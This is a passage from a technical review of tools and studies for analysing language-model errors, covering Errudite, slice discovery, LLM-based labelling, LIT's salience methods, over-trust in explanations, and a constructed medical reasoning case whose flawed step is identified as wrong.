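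In the second half of the session, participants explored the model freely and reported an average of 2.1 findings each. They strongly agreed that Errudite made findings easier to reach than their existing methods did (4.9 out of 5), and they were fairly confident that the findings were correct (4.0). They rated the query language 4.8 for usefulness and the rewrite rules 3.6. A few worried that edits could have unintended side effects.

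The study had no control condition in which people did the same task with scripts or by hand, and nobody checked the findings independently. The ratings therefore show that the experts liked the tool, but not that it led them to more or better conclusions. This problem does not affect the spread in the boundary groups, which comes from comparing the participants with one another.

The software is dated and requires Python 3.6 and a 2019 release of a language-processing library. Its graphical interface only handles questions about passages and images. For other tasks, Wu and colleagues direct developers to a programming notebook. LIT, which also lets users save slices, supports a wider range of tasks.

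### Searching for weak groups automatically

A query can test only a group that somebody has thought of. Slice discovery methods automatically search for groups with high error rates. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents an early example, Slice Finder, which was designed for data in tables. Each slice is a combination of column values, such as "country is Germany and gender is male".

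Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data. It first tests whether the model's average loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse, is higher in the slice by more than chance would explain. It then measures how large the difference is:

effect size = √2 × (average loss in slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

An effect size of 1 means the two averages differ by about one standard deviation. In one example, a model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28. For the about 400 people with doctorates, the average loss was 0.56 and the effect size was 0.33.

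Slice Finder starts with single conditions and adds more only when necessary, since short descriptions are easier to understand and usually cover more people. Testing many slices makes false alarms more likely. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is already 34%, and a real search may test thousands of slices. Slice Finder therefore adjusts its threshold during the search to limit the share of false discoveries. Errudite has no such safeguard, although a user who tries dozens of queries runs the same risk.

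Slice Finder can only use existing columns, and ordinary text has none. Later methods avoid this limitation by grouping instances with similar internal vectors, much as the neighbour lookup in Seq2Seq-Vis does. *BehaviorBox* (2025) names George, Spotlight and Domino as examples and notes that their developers tested them mainly on image classification. But these groups come without definitions, so somebody has to look at each group's members and work out what they have in common.

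### Whether discovered slices lead to correct conclusions

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

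Johnson and colleagues then collected photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of those tested, 35% were correct for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

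The students found the discovered slices easier to describe than the random samples, but descriptions that fitted most of the images were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. This is probably because these methods look for errors, so they can pick out the failures from a group that the model usually handles well, such as the few snowy street scenes in which it missed a stop sign. A person who sees only those images will wrongly blame the snow. Errudite's second principle guards against the same mistake.

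Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. So people often describe the same errors differently, just as Errudite's participants wrote different queries for the same category.

This is a small study of photographs, and the results may differ for text, but it is much stronger than the usual evidence. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), for example, all four participants preferred the new method to the alternative, but their preferences don't show whether the slices led them to true conclusions.

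*CB-SLICE* (2026) addresses the missing definitions differently. Many earlier methods find a slice first and then have a separate language model describe it, so the description may have little to do with why the images were grouped together. CB-SLICE works with models that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive their answer from those concepts. It groups errors by the concepts that contributed most to them, so each slice comes with its own explanation. It works only for models built this way, which excludes most language models.

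### Language models as labellers of inputs

Language models offer another way around the limits of Errudite's queries, because they can check conditions that are hard to express in code. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at 20 popular projects on a platform for sharing model evaluations and found that nearly all of the slices used existing labels or simple rules, such as text length. The paper, co-written by Errudite's lead author, introduces a system called SemSlicer. A user supplies a criterion such as "location", and a language model answers a yes-or-no question about every text in the dataset.

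This catches many instances that a keyword search misses. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location. A longer list of phrases, which the researchers wrote after reading 30% of those reviews, found 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of members it found with the share of its selections that were right, was 71.6% without human help and 75.9% when a person edited the question. Labelling 6,000 texts cost about $1.70 per slice, against an estimated $432 for human annotators. Yang and colleagues also examined 40 texts that SemSlicer had included but the original annotations had not, and judged that 24 of them did belong.

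Even rough slices were good enough to find weak spots. Seven of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole, and SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm. It did so even for comments that mention women, where its F1 score was only 42.5%. But these slices are defined by topic or by the people a text mentions, so the test doesn't show whether a model could reliably pick out questions that require several steps of reasoning.

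A criterion in plain words can also mean something other than what the user intended. One researcher asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher then realised that they were actually interested in power imbalances, and SemSlicer produced three new slices in seven minutes in total.

### Language models as labellers of errors

Other systems have a model read each wrong answer and describe what went wrong. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) did this for about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each error, the labelling model received the question, any reference answer and up to three correct responses from other models. It listed what a correct solution needed and labelled the first major error in the response. It then merged the labels into 17 categories.

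The largest category was leaving out a required element (15.6% of errors), followed by misinterpreting the task (11.5%). Logical reasoning errors made up 9.1%. The first result is useful because omissions are easy to overlook, and most readers in the experiment on moral reasoning missed them. The model labeled the errors in about three hours, which would have taken a person months.

It is less clear how reliable the labels are. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave a second model the assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. That test is easy, since a random alternative will often be obviously wrong. In a harder test, they reworded the instructions and compared 100 cases by hand. The error label changed in 25 of them, and most of the other differences were in how specific the label was.

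The categories also depend on the set-up. A larger sample with reworded instructions recovered 88% of the original categories, while a smaller model with half the original sample recovered 52%. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes individual errors, which researchers can observe, from categories, which are labels they choose and may not match any underlying weakness of the model. A count such as "17 kinds of error" therefore depends partly on how finely someone chose to sort the errors.

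Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, compared such labels with human ones. They explained 297 errors from 12 datasets by hand and sorted them into groups. GPT-4o's explanation matched the human one in 66.3% of cases. Its groups agreed much less with the human groups, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For school mathematics, GPT-4o explained 88.2% of the errors correctly but scored 0.04 for grouping, although this dataset had only 17 errors.

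GPT-4o's grouping score was 0.73 on artificial error descriptions that clearly belonged to separate types. So the model could sort distinct types well, and the difficulty seems to lie in real errors, which can often go into more than one group. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably explain more of the errors correctly. It is harder to predict whether they would match the human groups, because people don't agree on those either. Chirkova and colleagues don't report how well two human annotators would have agreed, so it is hard to judge how low a score of 0.14 is.

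Most of these methods also analyze only errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' 15.6% is a share of all errors, so it doesn't show how often models leave out something a task requires. *ProbeLLM* (2026) partly addresses this. It groups errors by vectors that represent both the question and a model-written description of the mistake, then compares cases at the edge of each group with similar questions that the model answered correctly. One method tested in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) also has a model describe how the questions answered wrongly differ from those answered correctly. Developers now use similar grouping methods on the much longer transcripts of AI agents.

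### Reproducing a group

An Errudite query returns the same group every time, as long as the software that labels entities stays the same. A language model's labels are reproducible only if the developer also fixes the model version, the instructions and the settings. SemSlicer, for example, uses a downloadable model without random choices for its final labelling step, so the same question always gives the same slice. But when Yang and colleagues had another model write a new version of the question in each of five runs, the F1 score for a single slice varied by up to 14 points.

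This freedom can also produce false findings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined statistical conclusions drawn from model-written labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one of the tested combinations of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference. That figure applies to someone who tries every combination and reports the best result, and the risk is much smaller for an analyst who tries only one. Requiring the same result from several combinations reduces the risk further.

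A sensible compromise is to let a model suggest categories and then treat each one as a hypothesis, as in Errudite. The developer writes the category as a fixed yes-or-no question, applies it to both correct and incorrect answers, and checks some of the labels by hand. The checking need not take long. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had software choose the most uncertain cases for an annotator to judge. For several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, 2–10% of the available labels were enough for competitive accuracy. The developer still only suspects what causes the errors in the resulting group, and must edit the input to test it, as in the example that replaced John Debney with "#".

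## Combining explanations, metrics and edited inputs in one interface (LIT)

A developer who wanted to measure a group of errors with Errudite and then look up similar training sentences with Seq2Seq-Vis had to set up two programs, each of which handled only a few kinds of task. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues at Google Research presented LIT in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020). It offers such functions in one browser window and works with many kinds of language model.

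In LIT, a user can search a table of instances, see the model's accuracy on any selection, open one instance to see which words seem to have affected the output, then edit it and run the model again. The displays are linked, so if the user selects a cluster on a map of the model's internal vectors, LIT recomputes the accuracy for that cluster. LIT can also make edits automatically, such as swapping "great" for "terrible" or translating a sentence into another language and back. It records which original each edited instance came from.

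### Typed fields

Each dataset and model in LIT declares its fields and their types, and LIT shows the displays that can read those types. The displays therefore contain little task-specific code.

Tenney and colleagues use the example of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If a man is playing the guitar, for instance, it follows that a man is making music. The declarations look like this:

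| Source | Field | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | `premise` | `TextSegment` | The first sentence |
| Dataset | `hypothesis` | `TextSegment` | The sentence that may follow from it |
| Dataset | `label` | `MulticlassLabel` | The correct answer |
| Model input | `premise`, `hypothesis` | `TextSegment` | The two sentences the model needs |
| Model output | `probas` | `MulticlassPreds`, with `parent="label"` | A probability for each possible answer |

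To compute accuracy, the metrics component looks for an output of type `MulticlassPreds`. The output's declaration lists the possible answers, which the component uses to turn the probabilities into a predicted label. The `parent` entry gives the field that holds the correct answer. The same component works with models that classify film reviews or toxic comments, because they declare an output of the same type.

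If a model also returns its internal vectors, as type `Embeddings`, LIT shows the map of vectors. The available displays therefore depend on what the model returns. A commercial model whose API returns only text would still work with the table and the editor, but not with the displays of attention or gradients.

This general design has drawbacks. Methods that manipulate a model's internal values need more code than in tools tied to one software framework. The original interface could also handle only about 10,000 examples at once, slightly fewer than the number of questions in the Errudite study.

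### Three case studies from 2020

Tenney and colleagues first tested how well a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, handles negation. The model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They searched for the word "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the model had classified correctly. With only 56 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, and the search left out other negations, such as "never".

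They then opened one of the negative reviews: "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A salience map, which shades each word by its estimated importance to the prediction, highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. The second edit is more informative, because a model that simply treated "not" as a negative word would have rated "not the worst" as negative. The map alone could not have shown how the model combines the words, because it scores each word separately.

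Another case study examined gender bias in a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from Winogender, a dataset in which each sentence mentions a worker, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. Tenney and colleagues selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model resolved 83% of male pronouns correctly and 37.5% of female ones.

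This is stronger evidence than a typical comparison between groups, because Winogender repeats each sentence changing only the pronouns, like a counterfactual edit applied to a whole group. But a model that was bad at female pronouns in general would produce the same gap, so a developer should also check occupations in which most workers are women.

In the last case study, Tenney and colleagues looked for the source of an error in a news summary by the model T5, which had written "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT showed that T5 gave "by" a probability of 28.7% in this phrase. A search like the one in Seq2Seq-Vis then retrieved the 25 training examples with the most similar internal vectors. They contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times, which Tenney and colleagues interpret as a strong prior toward the wrong phrase.

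The counts are not enough to support that interpretation. As in Seq2Seq-Vis, similar examples are not necessarily the cause of the error, and any that resemble the sentence about Cook would probably mention captains. A comparison with similar sentences that T5 summarised correctly would show whether the counts are unusual. Establishing the cause would require retraining the model without those examples.

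### Salience scores for generated text

When a model classifies a film review, a salience map explains a single label, but a current language model may produce hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on all the text before it. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) extended LIT to such models with a module called Sequence Salience. The user selects part of the output, and the module shades the earlier text according to its estimated influence on that part.

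The module offers two ways to score a token. Both start from the loss, which is low when the model gives the selected output a high probability:

L = −log P(selected output | all earlier text)

Each token enters the model as a vector of numbers, x₁ to x_d. The gradient, g₁ to g_d, measures how much the loss responds to a small change in each of those numbers. The two scores are:

gradient norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

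gradient times input = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_d x_d

Suppose a token's vector has only two numbers and its gradient is (3, −4). The gradient norm is 5, whatever the vector is. Gradient times input is 2 if the vector is (2, 1) and 0 if it is (4, 3). The two methods can therefore give the same token very different scores.

Gradient norm and gradient times input give different results because they measure different things. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to the token, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether the token made the output more or less likely. Gradient times input can be positive or negative, and it estimates how much the loss would change if the token's vector shrank to zero. The estimate is exact only if the loss changes at a constant rate as the vector shrinks, which is rarely true of a neural network.

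Prompts can contain thousands of tokens, so the module can add up the scores for each word, sentence or paragraph. This makes a long prompt easier to read but tends to give long sentences higher totals. For example, twenty tokens with a score of 0.05 each add up to 1.0, while three tokens with 0.3 each add up to only 0.9. With gradient times input, positive and negative scores can also cancel each other out. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look too important but report that this was not a major issue in the cases they tried.

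### A faulty example in a prompt

Tenney and colleagues imagine a developer whose app recommends dishes from a menu. The prompt includes three worked examples, each with a diner's tastes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma, is then given quiche Lorraine and a diner who likes cheese but can't eat eggs. It writes that the quiche contains eggs but still answers, "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

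The developer selects this recommendation to see what influenced it. *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial by Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR), gives a version of this case in which the instruction at the top of the prompt had the highest score. The analysis lines in the examples came next, and the highest-scoring of these was about onion soup. That line is correct that the soup contains onions, which the diner dislikes, but the recommendation after it is "You have to try it", probably because of a copy-and-paste error. After the developer corrected that recommendation, the model gave a suitable answer about the quiche.

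The corrected answer is good evidence that the faulty example contributed to the error. The map helped the developer find the example, but it highlighted the analysis, which was right. The developer noticed the mistake by reading the next line. PAIR reports that the map looked largely the same after the correction, so the developer could not have used it to check whether the prompt still contained the mistake.

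In another test, the developer added two principles to the prompt, one of which asked for clear advice about dietary restrictions. Moving both principles from before the examples to after them changed the salience map dramatically, but the recommendation remained similar.

### An arithmetic error that salience could not explain

PAIR's tutorial also applies the module to a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. A carnival booth sells $50 of popcorn a day and three times as much cotton candy. Over five days it pays $30 in rent and $75 for ingredients, and the question is how much it earns after these costs. The prompt contained the first four steps with their correct answers, so the model only had to do the last one:

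1. The booth sells $150 of cotton candy a day.
2. It takes in $200 a day in total.
3. It takes in $1,000 over five days.
4. Its costs are $105.
5. It earns $1,000 − $105 = $895.

A 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma set up the right subtraction but gave the result as $995. The map shaded the two numbers in the subtraction and all the earlier answers almost equally.

PAIR suspected that the calculation annotations in the prompt were confusing the model. GSM8K includes these to show when a model should use an external calculator, so the first answer appears as `<<50*3=150>>150`. After PAIR removed them, the shading concentrated on the numbers in the subtraction and the answers they came from, as PAIR had hoped, but the result was still wrong. A larger, 7-billion-parameter Gemma model produced a similar map and also got the answer wrong.

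Salience could not show what the model did wrong with the numbers because it only scores how much the output depends on each earlier token. The output depends on 1,000 and 105 whether the model subtracts them correctly or not.

The module can compute a map for any text, including an answer the model didn't give. When PAIR compared maps on the original prompt, the one for the correct answer, $895, looked much like the one for $995.

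Edits would be more useful here. The model's answer is 100 too high, perhaps because it subtracted only the 5 in 105 or made a mistake in borrowing. A developer could change the costs to $205, which makes the correct answer $795. The model will answer $995 again if it ignores the hundreds digit, or $895 if its answers are consistently 100 too high.

These Gemma models are small and date from 2024. Leading models now rarely get such sums wrong, but a map of a harder mistake would have the same limit.

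### Whether salience predicts the effect of an edit

Tenney and colleagues present salience methods as useful heuristics, but write that most of them "do not causally predict model behavior". Editing a highlighted word may change the output more than editing another word, but how often it does depends heavily on the method and the model.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used LIT to examine a film review and found that two explanation methods disagreed about the word "eastwood". It had the highest score of any word by gradient norm and the lowest by gradient times input. Neither score shows which method is right, so they created a test with a known answer.

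The researchers added made-up tokens to some of the training texts and let those tokens determine the label. The label depended on a single token in some versions, and on two tokens or their order in others. The trained models classified almost all new texts containing the tokens correctly, while models without this training did no better than chance, so the researchers could be confident that the trained models relied on the planted tokens. They then measured what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top.

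| Model and planted rule | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, one token | 0.99 | 0.29–0.59 |
| BERT, two tokens | 0.87–1.00 | 0.31–0.58 |
| LSTM, one token | 0.37–1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, two tokens | 0.50–0.56 | 0.35–0.92 |

The ranges cover three datasets. Gradient norm was excellent for BERT, while gradient times input was better in most tests of the LSTM, an older type of network. A method's good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. The planted rules were also extremely simple. Bastings and colleagues caution that salience doesn't reveal a model's logic or how parts of the input interact.

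Results for newer models are less encouraging. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. They blanked out tokens at random, with probabilities based on the salience scores, and measured how much the predictions changed. If the scores are accurate, keeping the high-scoring tokens should preserve the output, and removing them should change it.

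When Huang and Chan kept the high-scoring tokens, both plain gradients and gradient times input did better than random scores, averaging about 0.50 on one model and 0.47 on the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.37. When they removed the high-scoring tokens, these methods did better than random scores on one model (0.88 against 0.78) but not on the other (0.49 against 0.50). The gradient methods' advantage also appeared only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had ranked the wrong words highest.

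Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an earlier version of this measure. On one set of film reviews, random scores had beaten most methods but had kept about 80 words, compared with about 20 for the gradient methods. They therefore compared all methods with the same expected number of words. Their test still differs from a developer's edit, because a blanked-out token is unlike anything in normal text.

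Other researchers estimate a token's effect without gradients. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define this score:

A = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with one token unknown)]

Shilpika and colleagues treat a token as unknown by averaging the response's probability over every token that could stand in its place, weighted by how probable each one is. If the response has a probability of 20% with the original token and 5% with the token unknown, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The method needs token probabilities but not the model's internal values. They tested it on eight models but only seven prompts, too few to show how well it works in general.

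*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests a different approach for reasoning. It removes sentences from prompts, starting with those that have the highest scores, and measures how quickly the original output becomes less likely. The attribution graphs did better than the five underlying methods in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, but these results don't show how accurately the graphs predict the effect of any one edit.

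Like attention, salience is therefore most useful for deciding which of many possible edits to try first.

### Over-trust in explanations

People may not bother to test an explanation that looks convincing. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that Kaur and colleagues (2020) found data scientists often "misuse" interpretability tools and trust the results too much. The data scientists became overconfident that a model was correct even when the explanations were superficial, according to *Model Science* (2025). *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with more than 1,500 participants, in which people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong.

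More recent work suggests that the type of explanation matters. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) measured how often people agreed with a model's wrong predictions:

| What people saw with the prediction | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 47% |
| The model's confidence | 52% |
| Explanation by CoProNN | 48% |
| Explanation by TCAV | 45% |
| Explanation by GradSim | 63% |
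| Explanation by RepPoint | 69% |

GradSim and RepPoint, which explain a prediction by showing examples, were the only methods that led to much more agreement with wrong predictions. This is a reason to be cautious about LIT's search for similar training examples, which can make a wrong explanation of an error look well supported. TCAV, which LIT also offers, did not increase agreement.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) concluded that adding more information to an explanation leads people to support a model that doesn't deserve it. The study compared three explanations of a discriminatory model. One group saw a basic explanation, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics along with histograms and profiles of similar candidates. Each group had only 27 or 28 people, but the result is relevant to LIT,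 which can show all of these kinds of information at once.

The evidence of harm is weaker for written explanations. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument for an answer had much the same effect as a full reasoning trace. People accepted 75% of the correct answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. Without an explanation, they accepted 53% of the wrong ones, so the increase could be due to chance.

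Most of these participants had to decide whether to accept a prediction. A developer who uses LIT for error analysis often already knows that the output is wrong, but risks accepting the wrong cause. Kaur and colleagues' study is probably the closest to that situation. Tenney and colleagues also cite a 2023 study, co-written by several LIT developers, in which people could make sense of salience results while working on a task. But none of these studies tested whether LIT leads developers to the right cause.

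### LIT in 2026

PAIR's *Releases* page shows how LIT has grown beyond the 2020 version.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Early support for images and tables, and the TCAV method |
| 0.5 | Up to 100,000 examples, and a new name, the Learning Interpretability Tool |
| 1.1 | Sequence Salience |
| 1.1.1 | Salience for GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral |
| 1.3 | Prompt debugging on Google Cloud, including for Gemini |

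Development has since slowed. Google released *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) on 20 December 2024, and the package tracker Ecosyste.ms still listed it as the latest version at the start of December 2026. People still use LIT, which had 6,641 downloads in the preceding month, although automated installations can inflate such counts. The project's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page describes it as "under active development by a small team", which seems overstated after almost two years without a release. By August 2026, PAIR had archived two of its other visualization tools, Facets and LLM Comparator, but not LIT.

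Google still recommends LIT for work on Gemma prompts. *Prompt debugging with LIT*, in Google's developer documentation, suggests involving policy and legal staff as well as developers, since they can examine salience in a visual display. They may notice problems that developers miss, but they would need a clear warning that a highlighted sentence is not necessarily the cause of an error. Installation can also be awkward, and Google's own guide, *Using LIT with Gemma*, shows an error message about conflicting software packages during setup.

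LIT's built-in salience support covers older models, though developers can add others. Google's *LLM prompt debugging with the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) on GCP* shows how to connect LIT to Gemini, so that developers can edit prompts and compare responses. They can't compute either salience score this way, because both require gradients from inside the model.

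## What the three tools cannot show about a chain of reasoning

Salience could not explain the error in the carnival sum, but any reader can check that 1,000 − 105 is not 995. Other errors are harder to notice because every calculation in the trace is correct, but the model draws the wrong conclusion from the result.

### A constructed case

The following medical case is invented. A patient's blood contains 140 millimoles of sodium per litre, 100 of chloride and 12 of bicarbonate. It is acidic, with a pH of 7.29, and its carbon dioxide pressure is 26 mmHg. The question asks which acid–base disorders the patient has, and a model writes:

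1. The anion gap is 140 − 100 − 12 = 28, so the patient has a high-gap metabolic acidosis.
2. The delta ratio is (28 − 12) / (24 − 12) = 1.33.
3. A delta ratio of 1.33 indicates an added metabolic alkalosis.
4. The patient has a high-gap metabolic acidosis and a metabolic alkalosis.

In a high-gap metabolic acidosis, an acid such as lactic acid builds up in the blood. This raises the anion gap above its normal value of about 12 and uses up bicarbonate, which is normally about 24. The delta ratio divides the rise in the gap by the fall in bicarbonate. If the gap has risen much more than bicarbonate has fallen, something else, such as a metabolic alkalosis, has probably kept bicarbonate high.

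A ratio of 1.33 is too low to suggest an added metabolic alkalosis. *Human-in-the-Loop Performance of LLM-Assisted Arterial Blood Gas Interpretation* (Ayala-De la Cruz, Arenas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) takes a ratio between 1 and 2 as a sign of high-gap acidosis alone. Only a ratio above 2 suggests an added metabolic alkalosis or a chronic respiratory acidosis. *Analysis of acid–base disorders in an ICU cohort using a computer script* also puts the threshold for alkalosis at 2, though it describes the ratio as approximate. The guide *Mastering blood gas interpretation* subtracts the two changes instead of dividing them, which gives 16 − 12 = 4 here, and any result from −6 to +6 means no additional disorder. The carbon dioxide pressure is what doctors would expect with this acidosis, so the correct answer is a high-gap metabolic acidosis alone, and step 3 is the first wrong step.

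Real models have had trouble at this point. Ayala-De la Cruz and colleagues had three medical students enter 200 patients' results into ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. When the models both calculated and interpreted the values, their agreement with two pathologists on the full set of disorders was 0.61–0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81–0.91 when the students interpreted the values the models had calculated. Interpretation therefore seems to have been the weak point, although the students used the pathologists' thresholds and the models may have used others. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones would probably do better.

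### What each tool would display

Seq2Seq-Vis works with translation models. If a developer adapted it to this model, it would draw attention lines from "alkalosis" to earlier words, probably including 1.33, and list the other words the model might have written. The developer could force the words "no added disorder" in step 3 and see whether step 4 changed. That would be good evidence about the effect of step 3, but the developer would first have to suspect that step. The tool's lookup of similar training text might return a textbook sentence with the correct threshold, and a careful reader could then find the fault by luck.

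Errudite could group all questions that mention bicarbonate and show that the model does badly on them. The developer would still not know whether the model miscalculates the gap, misreads the ratio or ignores carbon dioxide.

A rewrite rule would be more useful, because the developer could use it to make many copies of the question with different chloride values. With sodium and bicarbonate unchanged, the delta ratio exceeds 2 only when chloride is below 92. If the model begins to report an alkalosis as soon as chloride falls below 104, where the ratio passes 1, it is probably using the wrong threshold. LIT allows the same edits. The developer could find the fault this way without reading a trace, but only if they think to vary chloride and know that the diagnosis should change at 92.

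LIT's salience map for step 3 would probably highlight "delta ratio" and 1.33, both of which are correct. The fault is a threshold the model never wrote down, so the map cannot highlight it.

### Where the gap comes from

None of the three tools represents a reasoning step as an object with its own properties. Errudite can query sentences and LIT can score their salience, but neither can record a judgment about a sentence, so a developer can't search for all traces in which the interpretation of the delta ratio is wrong.

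Dividing a trace into steps is relatively easy. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that starts each step with "Step" and a number, so a simple rule can split the text. Judging the steps is harder because a benchmark normally supplies only the correct final answer. In this case, it would give the diagnosis but not the correct way to interpret a ratio of 1.33.

Checking a trace for internal mistakes doesn't solve this problem. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in 67.1% of failed solutions to mathematical word problems, every equation was true. The two most common faults were a wrong plan carried out correctly and a misread question. One solution multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the question didn't call for, and made no mistake after that. A program that looks for false equations would also pass the blood-test trace, whose two equations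 are true.

The tools also don't record which steps depend on which. Step 4 depends on step 3, while the diagnosis of acidosis in step 1 does not. The order of the steps is a poor substitute for this record. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives an example about type 1 diabetes in which an error enters at step 2 and steps 3 and 4 look plausible. Only step 5 contains an obvious falsehood, "furosemide-producing beta cells" (beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug). Someone who marked the first obviously false sentence would choose the wrong step. The example uses a deliberately corrupted trace, so natural errors may be less well hidden.

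*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) records such links, which people marked in 31 traces and language models marked in another 1,260. The best model had an F1 score of 0.646 against the human annotations, so automatic links are usable but far from perfect. Lee and colleagues also tested a method that blocks a model's attention to one step and measures the effect on a later one, but it predicted the links little better than choosing the nearest earlier steps.

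Comparing steps across cases is difficult because models can word the same step in many ways. Another trace might read, "The gap has risen more than bicarbonate has fallen, so bicarbonate must have started high." This is the same mistake as step 3 in almost entirely different words, and it might appear at step 40. A text query would miss it. Grouping steps by their internal vectors might catch it, but would probably also include correct readings of the delta ratio, since they cover the same subject. Errudite's users found "multi-sentence" errors hard to define for a similar reason.

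A developer may not recognise a mistake even when the step that contains it is on the screen. *From Small to Large* (2026) shows answers from two Qwen models to the same medical question. Both are fluent, confident and about equally long, but they differ on one anatomical fact, which decides the answer. A reader who doesn't know the anatomy can't tell from the writing which one is right.

Long traces make all of this slower. Lee and colleagues divided traces into segments of a sentence or less, and traces from the model QwQ-32B averaged 455.6 segments per problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. If LIT stored one segment per row, their full collection of about 247,700 segments would be about 25 times the 10,000 examples that the 2020 version could handle at once, and more than twice the 100,000 that later versions allow. With a closed model, the developer may have only a summary that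 gives the diagnosis and leaves out step 3.

### Correct answers with wrong steps

If the question had asked only whether the patient has a high-gap metabolic acidosis, the model could have made the same mistake in step 3 and still correctly answered yes. A subgroup based on wrong answers would leave this case out. Errudite's principle of including correct answers would include it, but only as a success, with nothing to distinguish it from a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

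Older models often reached the correct final answer through a solution that contained an error. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians find the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by twelve versions of Qwen and Llama. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error for school mathematics (GSM8K), 18.8% for the harder MATH collection, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error, which raises these figures, and they discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators could not agree.

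The most comparable figures for recent models are lower. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

| Role of the false step | Solutions |
|---|---|
| The model corrected it, or made it while exploring an approach | 8 |
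| It concerned a side claim | 7 |
| It was a numerical or algebraic slip that left the answer unchanged | 7 |
| The argument for the answer depended on it | 2 |

In one of the last two, the question asked whether a mute raises or lowers one of a violin's resonance frequencies. The model argued that an amplitude would fall. Its answer was still right, because the frequency falls too.

The drop from 51.8% to 16% doesn't measure progress, because Yeadon and colleagues used different questions and did not count missing justifications. The lead author also had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 cases. Still, the table shows that a count of false steps can greatly overstate how often a correct answer rests on a bad argument.

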